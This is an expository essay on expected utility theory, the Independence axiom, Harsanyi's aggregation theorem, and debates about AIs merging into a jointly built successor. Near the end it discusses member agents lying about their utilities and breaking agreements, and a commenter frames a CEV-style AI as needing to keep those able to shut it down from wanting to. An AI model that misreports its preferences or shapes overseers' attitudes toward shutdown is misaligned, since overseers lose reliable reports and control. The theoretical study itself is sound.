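# Merging agents, concave preferences over lotteries, and the case against the Independence axiom

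## Expected utility, Independence and two meanings of "concave"

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses between gambles. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. Such an agent may toss a coin between two options it likes equally, but it never prefers the toss to both of them. Groups often do prefer the toss. For example, a couple who cannot agree on where to live may think a coin toss is fairer, and therefore better, than giving one partner their way. If a group, or a single agent made from several agents, can reasonably prefer a fair coin flip to each of the options it decides between, then the theory's Independence axiom is not a requirement of rationality for every agent.

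### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a 0.5 chance of $100, a 0.3 chance of $300 and a 0.2 chance of $200. A sure thing is a lottery with all the probability on one outcome. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes, and the theory treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. The expression pA + (1 − p)B denotes the mixture that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

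In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preferences between lotteries. In a common modern form there are four:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
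- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p above zero.

Continuity tends to be the axiom people object to most quickly. It implies that a small enough chance of death is worth running for $10, and many people think no chance is. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. In any case, an agent can prefer coin flips and still satisfy Continuity, so the dispute over merged agents is about Independence.

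Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, illustrates Independence with a holiday. A coin toss decides whether a traveller gets a trip to Freedonia or Sylvania. A second prospect is the same, except that the traveller also gets some spending money with the Freedonia trip. Anyone who would rather go to Freedonia with the money than without it should prefer the second prospect. The Sylvania trip has the same probability in both, so it should make no difference.

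Independence is attractive because a lottery yields only one of its prizes. Someone may like wine better than beer and still want beer with a curry, because the drink and the curry are part of the same meal. But a traveller who goes to Freedonia does not also go to Sylvania, and it is hard to see how the trip she doesn't take could make the other better or worse. Critics of Independence therefore have to explain how an outcome that did not happen can still matter to the choice. One explanation, from the argument about merged agents, is that the other branch of the coin toss may be the one in which another member of the group would have got her turn.

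### What the theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the outcomes of the lottery L and the p's their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory has an example that shows how utilities are assigned and how Independence is used. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. By Continuity, some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, is exactly as good to the traveller as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. By Independence, a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam stays exactly as good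 if the traveller replaces Bangkok with the 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The resulting lottery gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, which is the lottery's expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and the traveller's preferences would be the same. Because the scale is arbitrary, the numbers do not allow comparisons between people, which matters a good deal for groups. Two travellers could agree about every lottery over these cities even though one longs for Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad of three dull places. Anyone who wants to add up several people's utilities needs some further basis for putting them on a common scale.

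For the question about coin flips, the important result is that value is linear in probabilities. Write V for the value that an agent gives to a lottery. For an expected utility maximizer,

V(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·V(A) + (1 − p)·V(B),

and an average of two numbers is never larger than the larger of them.

Those two lines prove that an expected utility maximizer never has a preference for randomizing, that is, never strictly prefers a lottery between two options to each option for certain. The result also follows directly from Independence, without utilities. Suppose A is at least as good as B. By Independence, the ranking stays the same when each is mixed with A in the same proportions. Mixing A with A gives A, so A is at least as good as any mixture of A and B.

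The economist Mark Machina proposed a counterexample to Independence, which the lecture notes *Risk* present as follows. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a fair coin for it, because that is fairest. No assignment of utilities to "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" can reproduce this ranking. For example, if the first is worth 9 and the second 10, the toss is worth 9.5, and she should give the treat to Ben. Her preferences violate Independence if these are the only two outcomes, but *Risk* treats them as plainly rational. A defender of the theory can answer that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from simply getting it, with its own utility.

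The mother's violation of Independence is also a strong one. Gustafsson separates several versions of the axiom, and the weakest forbids only an outright reversal, in which someone prefers A to B but prefers a mixture containing B to the same mixture with A in B's place. The mother's preferences reverse in this way. She prefers Ben to Abbie as the recipient, but when each option is mixed half and half with "Ben gets the treat", the first becomes Ben for certain, the second becomes the coin toss, and she prefers the toss. Gustafsson's arguments that such a reversal is irrational need fewer assumptions than the arguments against milder violations.

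### Concave in goods, concave over lotteries

People often call preferences for randomizing "concave", which causes confusion because economists already use the word for something else. A concave curve bulges upwards, so a straight line between any two points on it lies on or below the curve. The two meanings differ in what is plotted on the horizontal axis.

In the older and more common use, "concave" describes utility as a function of money or some other good. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it has. Then $100 has utility 10, and a half chance of $100 (with nothing otherwise) has expected utility 5, the same as a sure $25. The gamble pays $50 on average, but the agent would swap it for any sure sum above $25. This risk aversion comes entirely from diminishing returns to money. The agent is still an expected utility maximizer, as shown by how it values different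 chances of the $100.

| Chance of $100 | Expected utility | Sure sum worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | $6.25 |
| 50% | 5 | $25 |
| 75% | 7.5 | $56.25 |
| 100% | 10 | $100 |

The middle column climbs in equal steps. All the bending is in the dollars, none in the probabilities.

*A note on concave utility functions* (Monti, Grant and Osherson, 2005) uses "concave" in this sense. It describes the classical theory of monetary bets, in which people maximize expected utility and have concave utility functions. The paper derives a prediction from this theory about bets at a fixed level of wealth and reports that people's behaviour does not match it. The classical theory may therefore be poor psychology, but a utility function that is concave in goods is compatible with Independence.

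The same is true of convex utility. The forum post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes people who pool all their money and give the pot to one of them at random. Someone whose utility is the square of their wealth would join in, because a sure $50 has utility 2,500 and a half chance of $100 has expected utility 5,000. This is not a preference for randomizing in the sense defined above, because the gamble mixes $100 with nothing, and this person would much rather have the $100 for sure than the gamble. The sure $50 they turned down is not one of the gamble's parts.

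For a value function that is concave over lotteries, the horizontal axis is probability. Such a function rates a mixture at least as high as the average of its parts:

V(pA + (1 − p)B) ≥ p·V(A) + (1 − p)·V(B).

With concave preferences, the equality in expected utility theory becomes an inequality, so an agent can prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one alone. For example, suppose an agent acts for two members, one who wants X and one who wants Y. Each has utility 1 for their own goal and 0 for the other's. The agent scores a lottery by the lower of the two members' expected utilities. X for certain scores 0 because the member who wants Y gets nothing, and Y for certain scores 0 for the same reason. A fair coin flip between X and Y scores ½.

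The example illustrates a general result. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) proves that, with finitely many outcomes, a value function is continuous and concave exactly when it scores each lottery by the lowest of some collection of expected utilities. If the collection is infinite, "lowest" means the greatest lower bound, which may not be attained by any member. Several earlier economics papers had claimed or implied that some utility function in the collection always attains it, but this paper gives a counterexample with just three outcomes. The problem arises at the edges of the space of lotteries, where a concave function can become infinitely steep. The curve √(p(1 − p)) does this at p = 0 and p = 1, so no straight line of finite slope can touch it at either end and stay above it elsewhere. At such points, the collection contains expected utilities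 arbitrarily close to the function's value, but none equal to it.

Even people discussing lotteries use "convex" and "concave" inconsistently. One commenter on the forum post *the case for convexity* objected that the post had the two terms the wrong way round.

### Quasi-concavity, and three curves between two outcomes

An agent can have a value function that is concave over lotteries and still satisfy Independence. Suppose there are only two outcomes, one better than the other, and p is the probability of the better one. An agent that scores lotteries by √p has a concave value function, but it ranks lotteries exactly as an agent that scores them by p does, because both always prefer a higher p. The two agents therefore make the same choices, and both satisfy Independence. Choices reveal a ranking of lotteries, and many different functions can represent the same ranking.

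Quasi-concavity is a weaker property. A quasi-concave value function rates a mixture at least as high as the worse of its parts. This depends only on the ranking, so stretching or squeezing the scale of values without changing their order cannot create or destroy quasi-concavity, though it can easily destroy concavity. In the mother's problem, let p be the chance that Ben gets the treat, and consider three ways of valuing the lotteries between the two children. For simplicity, the two curved ones favour neither child.

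| Value function | p = 0 | p = ¼ | p = ½ | p = ¾ | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dome, concave: 4p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bell, quasi-concave only: the dome cubed | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |

The straight line represents an expected utility maximizer who favours Ben. Like any straight line that isn't flat, it peaks at an end. The dome and the bell both peak at the fair toss, so both represent a preference for randomizing. The bell is not concave, however. A quarter chance for Ben is an even mixture of no chance and a half chance, so concavity would require a value of at least 0.5 there, and the bell gives 0.42. But the bell is the dome cubed, and cubing positive numbers never changes their order. A mother with the dome and a mother with the bell would therefore rank all lotteries the same way, so no observer could tell them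 apart by their choices.

A concave curve gives the same ranking as this bell-shaped one. Some quasi-concave rankings can't be represented by any concave curve, which makes it harder to find axioms for concave preferences than for quasi-concave ones. A curve with a dip in the middle isn't even quasi-concave, because an agent with that curve would rate the toss below both of the sure options.

### The members' utilities as coordinates

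With two members, it is often more useful to plot each lottery as a point, with one member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If both members are expected utility maximizers, a mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points, because each of its coordinates is a weighted average of theirs. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible points at which neither member can gain without the other losing.

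The frontier for the single treat is a straight line. Suppose each child has utility 1 for getting the treat and 0 for not getting it. Giving it to Abbie is the point (1, 0), giving it to Ben is (0, 1), and the fair toss is (½, ½). Other odds give the remaining points on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and nothing feasible lies beyond that line.

Suppose instead that the treat is a cake the mother can cut, and that each child's utility is the square root of their share. Cutting it 64 to 36 gives the point (0.8, 0.6), and cutting it evenly gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). The frontier is a quarter of a circle. The mother could still toss a coin for the whole cake, but that gives only (0.5, 0.5), and both children would rather have half the cake for certain.

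Rescaling one child's utility stretches the picture along one axis. A flat frontier stays flat and a curved one stays curved, so the difference between the treat and the cake does not depend on comparing the children's utilities. The point at which the children do equally well does depend on such a comparison. If Ben's utility for the treat were 2 instead of 1, equalizing their expected utilities would require giving Abbie a two-thirds chance of getting it instead of flipping a fair coin.

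Expected utility theory can handle the cake. The frontier curves because the children's utilities are concave in goods, and the points in the middle are sure outcomes, to which a mother can assign any utility she likes. If she adds the two children's utilities, an even cut gives a total of 1.41, while giving everything to one child gives 1. With the treat, only a lottery reaches the middle of the frontier. A mother who prefers the middle to both ends therefore prefers to randomize, and no utility function on the two outcomes can represent that preference.

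## Why two expected utility maximizers may refuse to merge into a third

Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge into one company. When they trade, they keep paying to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but makes it more expensive to keep managers working for the owners rather than for themselves. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that two AIs would face the same choice and might find merging much more attractive than corporations do.

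Dai used "merger" to mean that the two AIs build a third AI and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The successor would maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, which ranks options the same way as a weighted sum. The AIs would only need to check once, while building the successor, that it would maximize the agreed function, whereas a company has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists. Dai thought this check would be much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running.

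If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained, maximizing a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting a common utility function, if a trusted third party helped verify and enforce the agreement. That process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would remain.

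The proposal assumes that each AI would consent to such a successor, but within two months Dai had found cases in which one of them would refuse. A theorem from welfare economics leaves very little room for a better formula than the weighted sum.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from premises that do not mention adding anything up. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a compact modern version with three of them:

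- Each member's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ.

The third premise concerns preferences ex ante, before anyone knows how a lottery will turn out. Members compare the chances they face, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. This still permits some perverse groups, such as one that maximizes minus the sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) rules them out with a stronger premise called Ex-Ante Pareto: if one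 lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Their explanation of the theorem uses Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like coconuts least. Suppose the group assigns the value 0 to both getting coconuts, and consider two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has a half chance of an apple and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be indifferent too.

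The group is also an expected utility maximizer, so it values the first toss at half the value of both people getting the fruit they like. It values the second at half the value of only Ann getting hers plus half the value of only Bob getting his. Since the two tosses are equally good, the value of satisfying both people equals the value of satisfying Ann plus the value of satisfying Bob. When only one person's fruit is at stake, the group must rank lotteries as that person does, so Ann's and Bob's contributions are each a fixed multiple of their own utility.

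Hänni's proof covers any finite number of outcomes and members. Suppose the group's utility function could not be written as a combination of the members' functions. Then one could shift a little probability between outcomes so that the group's expected utility rose while every member's stayed the same. The group would prefer one of two lotteries that all its members regard as equally good, which the third premise forbids.

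The theorem leaves the weights open. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, since the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the scales and add the utilities. Two agents negotiating a merger still have the weights to bargain over, because the weights decide whose goals the successor will favour.

The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* questions the theorem by applying the same reasoning to holidays that differ only in distance and duration. Suppose a travel agency also sells lotteries between holidays, and a customer treats a lottery's distance and duration as the averages across its prizes. If the customer's value for any holiday or lottery depends only on these two numbers and follows the expectation rule, it must be a weighted sum of them. This rules out customers for whom each extra kilometre matters less than the last. Each premise seems harmless alone,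 but together they require the value of a holiday with the lottery's average distance and duration to equal the average value of the lottery's prizes.

A reader commented on the post that, by this standard, any proof of a surprising result from plausible premises would be a trick. The objection is fair, but the post does identify which premise makes the theorem so strong. In the treat example, a group that meets the premises must value the fair coin toss exactly halfway between the two sure options, while the mother rates it above both. She can respect every unanimous preference of her children and still fail Harsanyi's second premise, because her own preferences violate Independence.

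Harsanyi also explained in a note that by "social" preferences he always meant one individual's value judgments about social welfare, so he was not describing a bargain. A person can make such a judgment without the consent of the people who do badly by it, but a voluntary merger requires its members' consent. The three premises don't ensure that each member does better inside the group than outside it.

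The theorem also assumes that the members agree about probabilities, and it no longer holds when their beliefs differ, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. The members in the next example disagree only about what they want.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai's second message on the subject, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (September 2008), describes two AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they could both fail by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each, so they have something to gain from cooperating.

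Suppose the two AIs build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities. It gets 1 for reaching the paperclip target and 1 for reaching the staple target. Since it can reach only one, it will pursue whichever it is more likely to reach, even if the difference is tiny. If both AIs know these chances beforehand, the one with the harder goal knows that the successor will never pursue that goal.

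Dai's message gives no probabilities, so the ones here are illustrative. The successor would have a 0.52 chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 0.50 chance if it pursued staples. Without a merger, the two AIs would fight, and each would have a 0.20 chance of reaching its own target.

| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
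| Conflict | 0.20 | 0.20 | No merger |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.52 | 0 | Staple AI refuses |
| Sum with a weight below about 0.49 on paperclips | 0 | 0.50 | Paperclip AI refuses |
| Fair coin decides the goal | 0.26 | 0.25 | Both accept |

Adjusting the weights does not help. If paperclips have weight w and staples have weight 1 − w, the successor compares 0.52w with 0.50(1 − w), which are equal when w is 25/51, or about 0.49. It always makes paperclips if w is higher than that and always makes staples if w is lower. At exactly 25/51 it is indifferent. It might then toss a coin, but it would have no reason to prefer that to making paperclips every time, so the staple AI could not rely on it to do so.

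With these numbers, both AIs gain from any lottery that gives paperclips a chance between about 0.38 and 0.60, so the coin toss does not have to be exactly fair. A successor that scored lotteries by the lower of the two expected utilities would choose staples with probability 0.51 to make up for their lower odds of success, giving each AI an expected utility of about 0.255. But this successor prefers to randomize, so it is not an expected utility maximizer.

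Dai wrote that the weaker AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success. That seems to assume that the two sides are evenly matched and that the successor is very likely to succeed at whatever it tries. The argument needs only that the weaker side has some chance of success without the merger and none with it.

The refusal also depends on the AIs knowing the odds in advance. Suppose they think it equally likely that paperclips will turn out to have the 0.52 chance and staples the 0.50, or the other way round. An equal-weight successor would wait to see which goal was easier and pursue that one. Each AI would expect half of 0.52, or 0.26, and both would accept. Their uncertainty about the world gives each goal an even chance of being chosen, as a coin flip would, but with a slightly better expected result because the successor always pursues the easier goal.

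Dai concluded that, when the odds are known, two AIs that count as rational may be unable to agree on a rational successor but able to agree on one that is irrational under standard decision theory. We should therefore not expect AIs to keep to the standard theory, and we need a broader account of rationality. Dai's explanation was that the theory seems to have developed around individual decisions, while an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group, either because it came from a merger or because its designers built it to benefit a whole society. The message includes a second example, about a locked safe, in which differing beliefs rather than differing goals prevent the merger.

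The refusal follows from the numbers, but the conclusion about rationality needs further argument, because the two AIs might instead toss the coin themselves and then build an ordinary expected utility maximizer for the winner.

A commenter gave a similar example under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about designing an AI to serve all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The commenter raised the target to 90% of the universe and gave each side a 30% chance of winning a fight. If the AI must leave neither side with lower expected utility than it would have had without the AI, the AI has to prefer a 50/50 lottery to either certain outcome.

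The reply was that agents with such all-or-nothing goals, who would rather fight than compromise, have no right to a guarantee, and that people who had time to reflect would not be like that. The commenter answered that anyone with the power to shut the project down has to be kept from wanting to. The commenter also argued more generally that fairness can put the most preferred outcome on a flat part of the Pareto frontier, as it does for the mother with one treat. This partly answers the reply, because a frontier can be flat even when no agent has all-or-nothing goals.

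### Two agents who want cake

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, gives an example with a flat frontier and a good that can be divided. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in the amount of cake they get, so the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. If they form a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, there are only three possibilities:

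- The successor puts more weight on Alice's utility and gives her all the cake.
- It puts more weight on Bob's utility and gives him all the cake.
- It weights them equally and does not care who gets the cake.

Bob would object to the first and Alice to the second. The third allows an even split but gives the successor no reason to choose one, since five cakes each and ten for Alice alone both total ten. If Bob's cakes were slightly cheaper to deliver, the successor would send him all ten. Ngo objects that once the two have merged, nothing in the successor separately protects either one's interests. Alice and Bob might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum can't include that.

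One can defend the third successor. An agent whose utility is linear in cake has no objection to getting everything half the time and nothing the other half. If Alice and Bob don't yet know whose cakes will be cheaper, and the chances are equal, both may expect more cake from a successor that always favors whoever's cakes are cheaper than from an even split. Ngo accepts this but thinks the arrangement fails quickly when the bargaining is less than ideal. For instance, Bob might find a way to make his cakes slightly cheaper than Alice's every time.

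Suppose Alice and Bob instead build a successor that values equality. It maximizes expected utility, and its utility for an outcome is the square root of Alice's cakes plus the square root of Bob's. It will split ten cakes evenly, for a score of 4.47. It is then offered a coin toss in which the winner gets twelve cakes and the loser gets none. Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, since each expects six cakes instead of five. But the successor scores either result of the toss at √12, or 3.46, so it declines. The forum post on CEV stressed the danger that an AI with an extra term for equality in its utility function may make a choice that everyone it serves thinks is worse.

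The successor can avoid this by adding the square roots of the numbers of cakes Alice and Bob each expect before the toss, instead of the numbers they end up with. The toss then scores √6 + √6, or 4.90, and the successor accepts it, as both members want. Giving all twelve cakes to Alice still scores 3.46, as does giving them all to Bob. The successor therefore prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes, which violates Independence.

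## Would a weighted sum and a coin flip do the same job?

One reader's first thought on Dai's example was that the paperclip and staple AIs could toss a coin and then build a maximizer for the winner. In 2025, a commenter replying to Ngo turned this into a general objection. A sensible merger gives its members a pair of expected utilities on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise they would choose a better merger. The successors that reach the frontier are the ones that maximize some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The members still have to bargain over which point on the frontier to choose, but they can reach it with a weighted-sum maximizer and at most a coin toss, without building an agent that violates Independence.

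A participant in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem recalled proposing this idea by email as early as January 2011. In another thread, a commenter divided any conflict between AIs into bargaining, which decides the point they will aim for, and enforcement, which they can achieve by merging. In this version, the members agree on a probability distribution over weights, draw one set, and build the successor with it. The commenter thought AIs would find enforcement easy and bargaining hard, mostly because nobody has worked out exactly how bargaining differs from extortion.

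### Why every point on the frontier maximizes a weighted sum

Each plan that two agents could agree on can be plotted as a point (x, y), where x and y are their expected utilities. They can also agree to toss a coin between any two plans, at any odds, so the set of feasible points is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Now take any point P = (a, b) on the Pareto frontier. The points that both agents would like better than P are those with x > a and y > b. They fill a quadrant above and to the right of P, and this quadrant is convex too. None of its points is feasible, because P is on the frontier. Between two convex sets that do not overlap, one can always draw a straight line with one set on each side. So there are numbers w₁, w₂ and c, with w₁ and w₂ not both zero, such that

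w₁x + w₂y ≤ c for every feasible point, and
w₁x + w₂y ≥ c for every point in the quadrant.

Neither weight can be negative. If w₁ were negative, moving far enough to the right inside the quadrant would bring the sum below c. Since P is feasible, its sum is at most c. The quadrant also contains points arbitrarily close to P, so P's sum is at least c. P's sum therefore equals c, and since no feasible point has a higher sum, P maximizes the weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂.

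The line through P is a supporting line, meaning it touches the feasible set at P and has the whole set on one side. Its slope gives the ratio of the weights. Conversely, if a successor maximizes a weighted sum with both weights positive, the plan it chooses is on the frontier, because any plan that was better for one member and no worse for the other would have a higher sum. If Bob's weight is zero, the chosen plan may not be on the frontier, since the successor ignores Bob and might waste things he could have used.

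The proof depends on the coin tosses. Suppose the mother with one treat could instead give each child a biscuit, which each child values at 0.4. Without a coin, her options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The biscuits are on the frontier, because neither child can do better without the other doing worse. But no weighted sum selects them. If the two weights add up to 1, one child has a weight of at least 0.5, so giving that child the treat scores at least 0.5, while the biscuits score 0.4. If the mother can toss a coin for the treat, each child can have an expected utility of 0.5, so the biscuits are no longer on the frontier.

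### Curved frontiers

On a curved frontier, the members don't need a coin. Suppose a successor divides a cake between Abbie and Ben, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. With equal weights, the successor maximizes √s + √(1 − s), where s is Abbie's share. Giving Abbie slightly more cake raises her utility at the rate 1/(2√s) and lowers Ben's at the rate 1/(2√(1 − s)). These rates are equal only when s is one half, so the successor cuts the cake evenly, while unequal weights would give an uneven division.

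| Weight on Abbie | Abbie's share | Abbie's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4/7 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3/4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Each set of weights has exactly one best division, so the children can bargain over the weights as if they were bargaining over the cake. A small change in prices also changes that division only slightly. Ngo objected that an equal-weight successor to Alice and Bob would give Bob every cake if his were slightly cheaper. But if both have square-root utilities, the budget covers ten of Alice's cakes, and Bob's cakes cost a tenth less than hers, the successor gives Alice about 4.7 cakes and Bob about 5.8.

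With square-root utilities, Alice and Bob would also turn down the coin toss for twelve cakes, which they both wanted to take when their utilities were linear. Five cakes for certain give each of them a utility of 2.24, while an even chance of twelve gives an expected utility of 1.73. Ordinary concavity in goods is enough to explain the refusal, without any violation of Independence.

A frontier can curve even if both members' utilities are linear. One of Ngo's commenters pointed out that each extra cake for the same person may cost more than the last. If x cakes for one person cost x² dollars, $100 buys ten cakes for Alice alone or about seven for each of the two people. Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the mother will give out a hundred treats over the years, and each child's utility is the square root of the number they receive. Using one coin toss to decide who gets all hundred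 gives each child an expected utility of 5, while taking turns gives each about 7.

These cases support the commenter who made the objection, and who expected realistic agents to have curved frontiers because they care about more than one cake. Ngo argued in another exchange that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. He is right about the single cake, because both children do better with an even cut. But by the commenter's argument, the children should toss a coin for the single treat, not for the cake, and with the treat, choosing a winner at random is exactly on the frontier.

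### Flat stretches and the toss before the merger

Every point on a flat stretch has the same supporting line, so a successor with that line's weights is indifferent among those points. In the paperclip example, this successor puts a weight of about 0.49 on paperclips. It may toss a coin but has no preference for doing so.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asked why the members would not just merge into this successor. They couldn't be sure what it would do. Suppose they merge and then learn that making staples has a 0.51 chance of success, not the 0.50 they expected. The successor now scores staples at 0.26 and paperclips at 0.255, so it makes staples every time and the paperclip AI gets nothing. If the AIs had instead tossed a fair coin before learning this and built a maximizer for the winner, the paperclip AI would still have had its 0.26 chance of success,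 and the staple AI would have had a 0.255 chance.

Sudhir also thought that a merger would involve a coin only at a corner of the frontier, where several supporting lines meet. But successors with any of those lines' weights can choose the corner point, so a coin has no effect there. A coin matters on a flat stretch, where it selects between successors that do different things.

To reach a particular point on a flat stretch, the members find the two ends of the stretch and choose odds that average out to that point. If the AIs want equal expected utilities, they can weight the coin slightly towards staples. The winner's maximizer pursues only the winner's goal, so it does not face a tie. With three or more members, the flat stretch can be a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape, and the lottery may need as many possible successors as members.

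The method has a small gap where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve. The only supporting line at the join is the one along the flat stretch, so a successor that would choose the join is indifferent between it and the rest of the stretch. Changing the successor's weights slightly removes the indifference, but the successor then chooses a nearby point on the curve instead of the join.

This answers part of Dai's 2008 conclusion. With a trusted coin, the two AIs can agree on a rational successor after all, though they do not know in advance which one it will be.

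### Does the pair have a preference?

Dai considered this solution in the discussion under Alex Mennen's post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, where he had argued that fairness can make a point on a flat frontier the most preferred one. He accepted that the coin works technically but did not find it satisfying. In his view, the members' joint preferences violate the axioms, and those preferences alone determine which lottery is chosen. The successor only carries out one of the lottery's results and does not embody what the members jointly wanted. Dai argued that if someone can implement their preferences only by tossing a coin to decide which expected utility maximizer to build, they do not have the preferences of an expected utility maximizer.

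Ngo made the related complaint that Harsanyi's theorem requires a group to have one weighted sum, not a lottery over several. A group that insists on tossing a coin first therefore does not fit the theorem, even if the winner's successor satisfies all the axioms.

The disagreement is over what it means for agents to have preferences "jointly", a question someone put to Dai. Neither AI prefers the toss to both sure options. The paperclip AI ranks certain paperclips first, the toss second and certain staples last, and the staple AI ranks them in the opposite order. The toss comes first only in the pair's joint ranking, which one has to construct from what the two AIs would agree to.

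The agreement also depends on what each AI could get without one. Suppose the paperclip AI had a 0.40 chance of winning a fight instead of 0.20, and the staple AI had a 0.05 chance. The paperclip AI would now reject a fair toss, which gives it 0.26, and would insist on at least a 77% chance of its goal. The pair would choose a different lottery even though the available lotteries and the members' goals are the same. Their choice therefore looks more like the terms of a treaty than a single agent's preference, and a treaty does not have to satisfy Independence.

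The distinction is less clear if ordinary agents are themselves coalitions. Ngo thinks they are, and he wants a theory of agency that applies equally to people, their inner parts, companies and countries. On that view, someone who tosses a coin to settle an inner conflict is both a group agreeing on a lottery and an individual preferring one. One commenter objected that a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want, so the theory could still begin with individuals. Ngo compared that to doing economics without companies because people could make all the same contracts separately. He added that anyone who talks about individual rationality has already decided which coalitions count as individuals.

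The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed making the successor's utility function depend on a coin toss. For instance, the successor could value paperclips if the coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. It would still maximize expected utility, but over outcomes that include how the coin fell. When a commenter asked Dai about this proposal, he thought it seemed too much of a hack, though he wasn't sure. He asked for a general way of combining preferences that would produce the same solution and also give sensible results in other cases.

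### Broken promises, false reports and unforeseen decisions

Ngo's main reply is that agents usually can't carry out the ideal merger, because once the coin lands, the loser gets nothing from keeping the agreement and has a strong reason to break it. If the staple AI still has its factories when paperclips win, it may decide to fight.

Members can also lie about their utilities, because they usually have to ask each other for them before they can build a successor that maximizes the sum. Suppose Abbie and Ben both have square-root utilities, scaled from 0 for no cake to 1 for the whole cake. If both report honestly, the successor divides the cake evenly and each gets a utility of 0.71. If Ben falsely reports that his utility equals his share, b, the successor maximizes √(1 − b) + b and gives him three quarters of the cake. His true utility rises to 0.87, while Abbie's falls to 0.50. If Abbie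 tells the same lie, the reported frontier is flat, so every division of the whole cake gives the same sum and the successor has no reason to choose the even one.

Ngo's third reason is that two agents cannot foresee every decision their successor will face. To bargain directly over outcomes, they would have to specify one for every possible situation. He thinks they would do better to bargain over a method of making decisions, which can also handle situations they did not consider. He would still use standard bargaining theories to work out which method they should choose.

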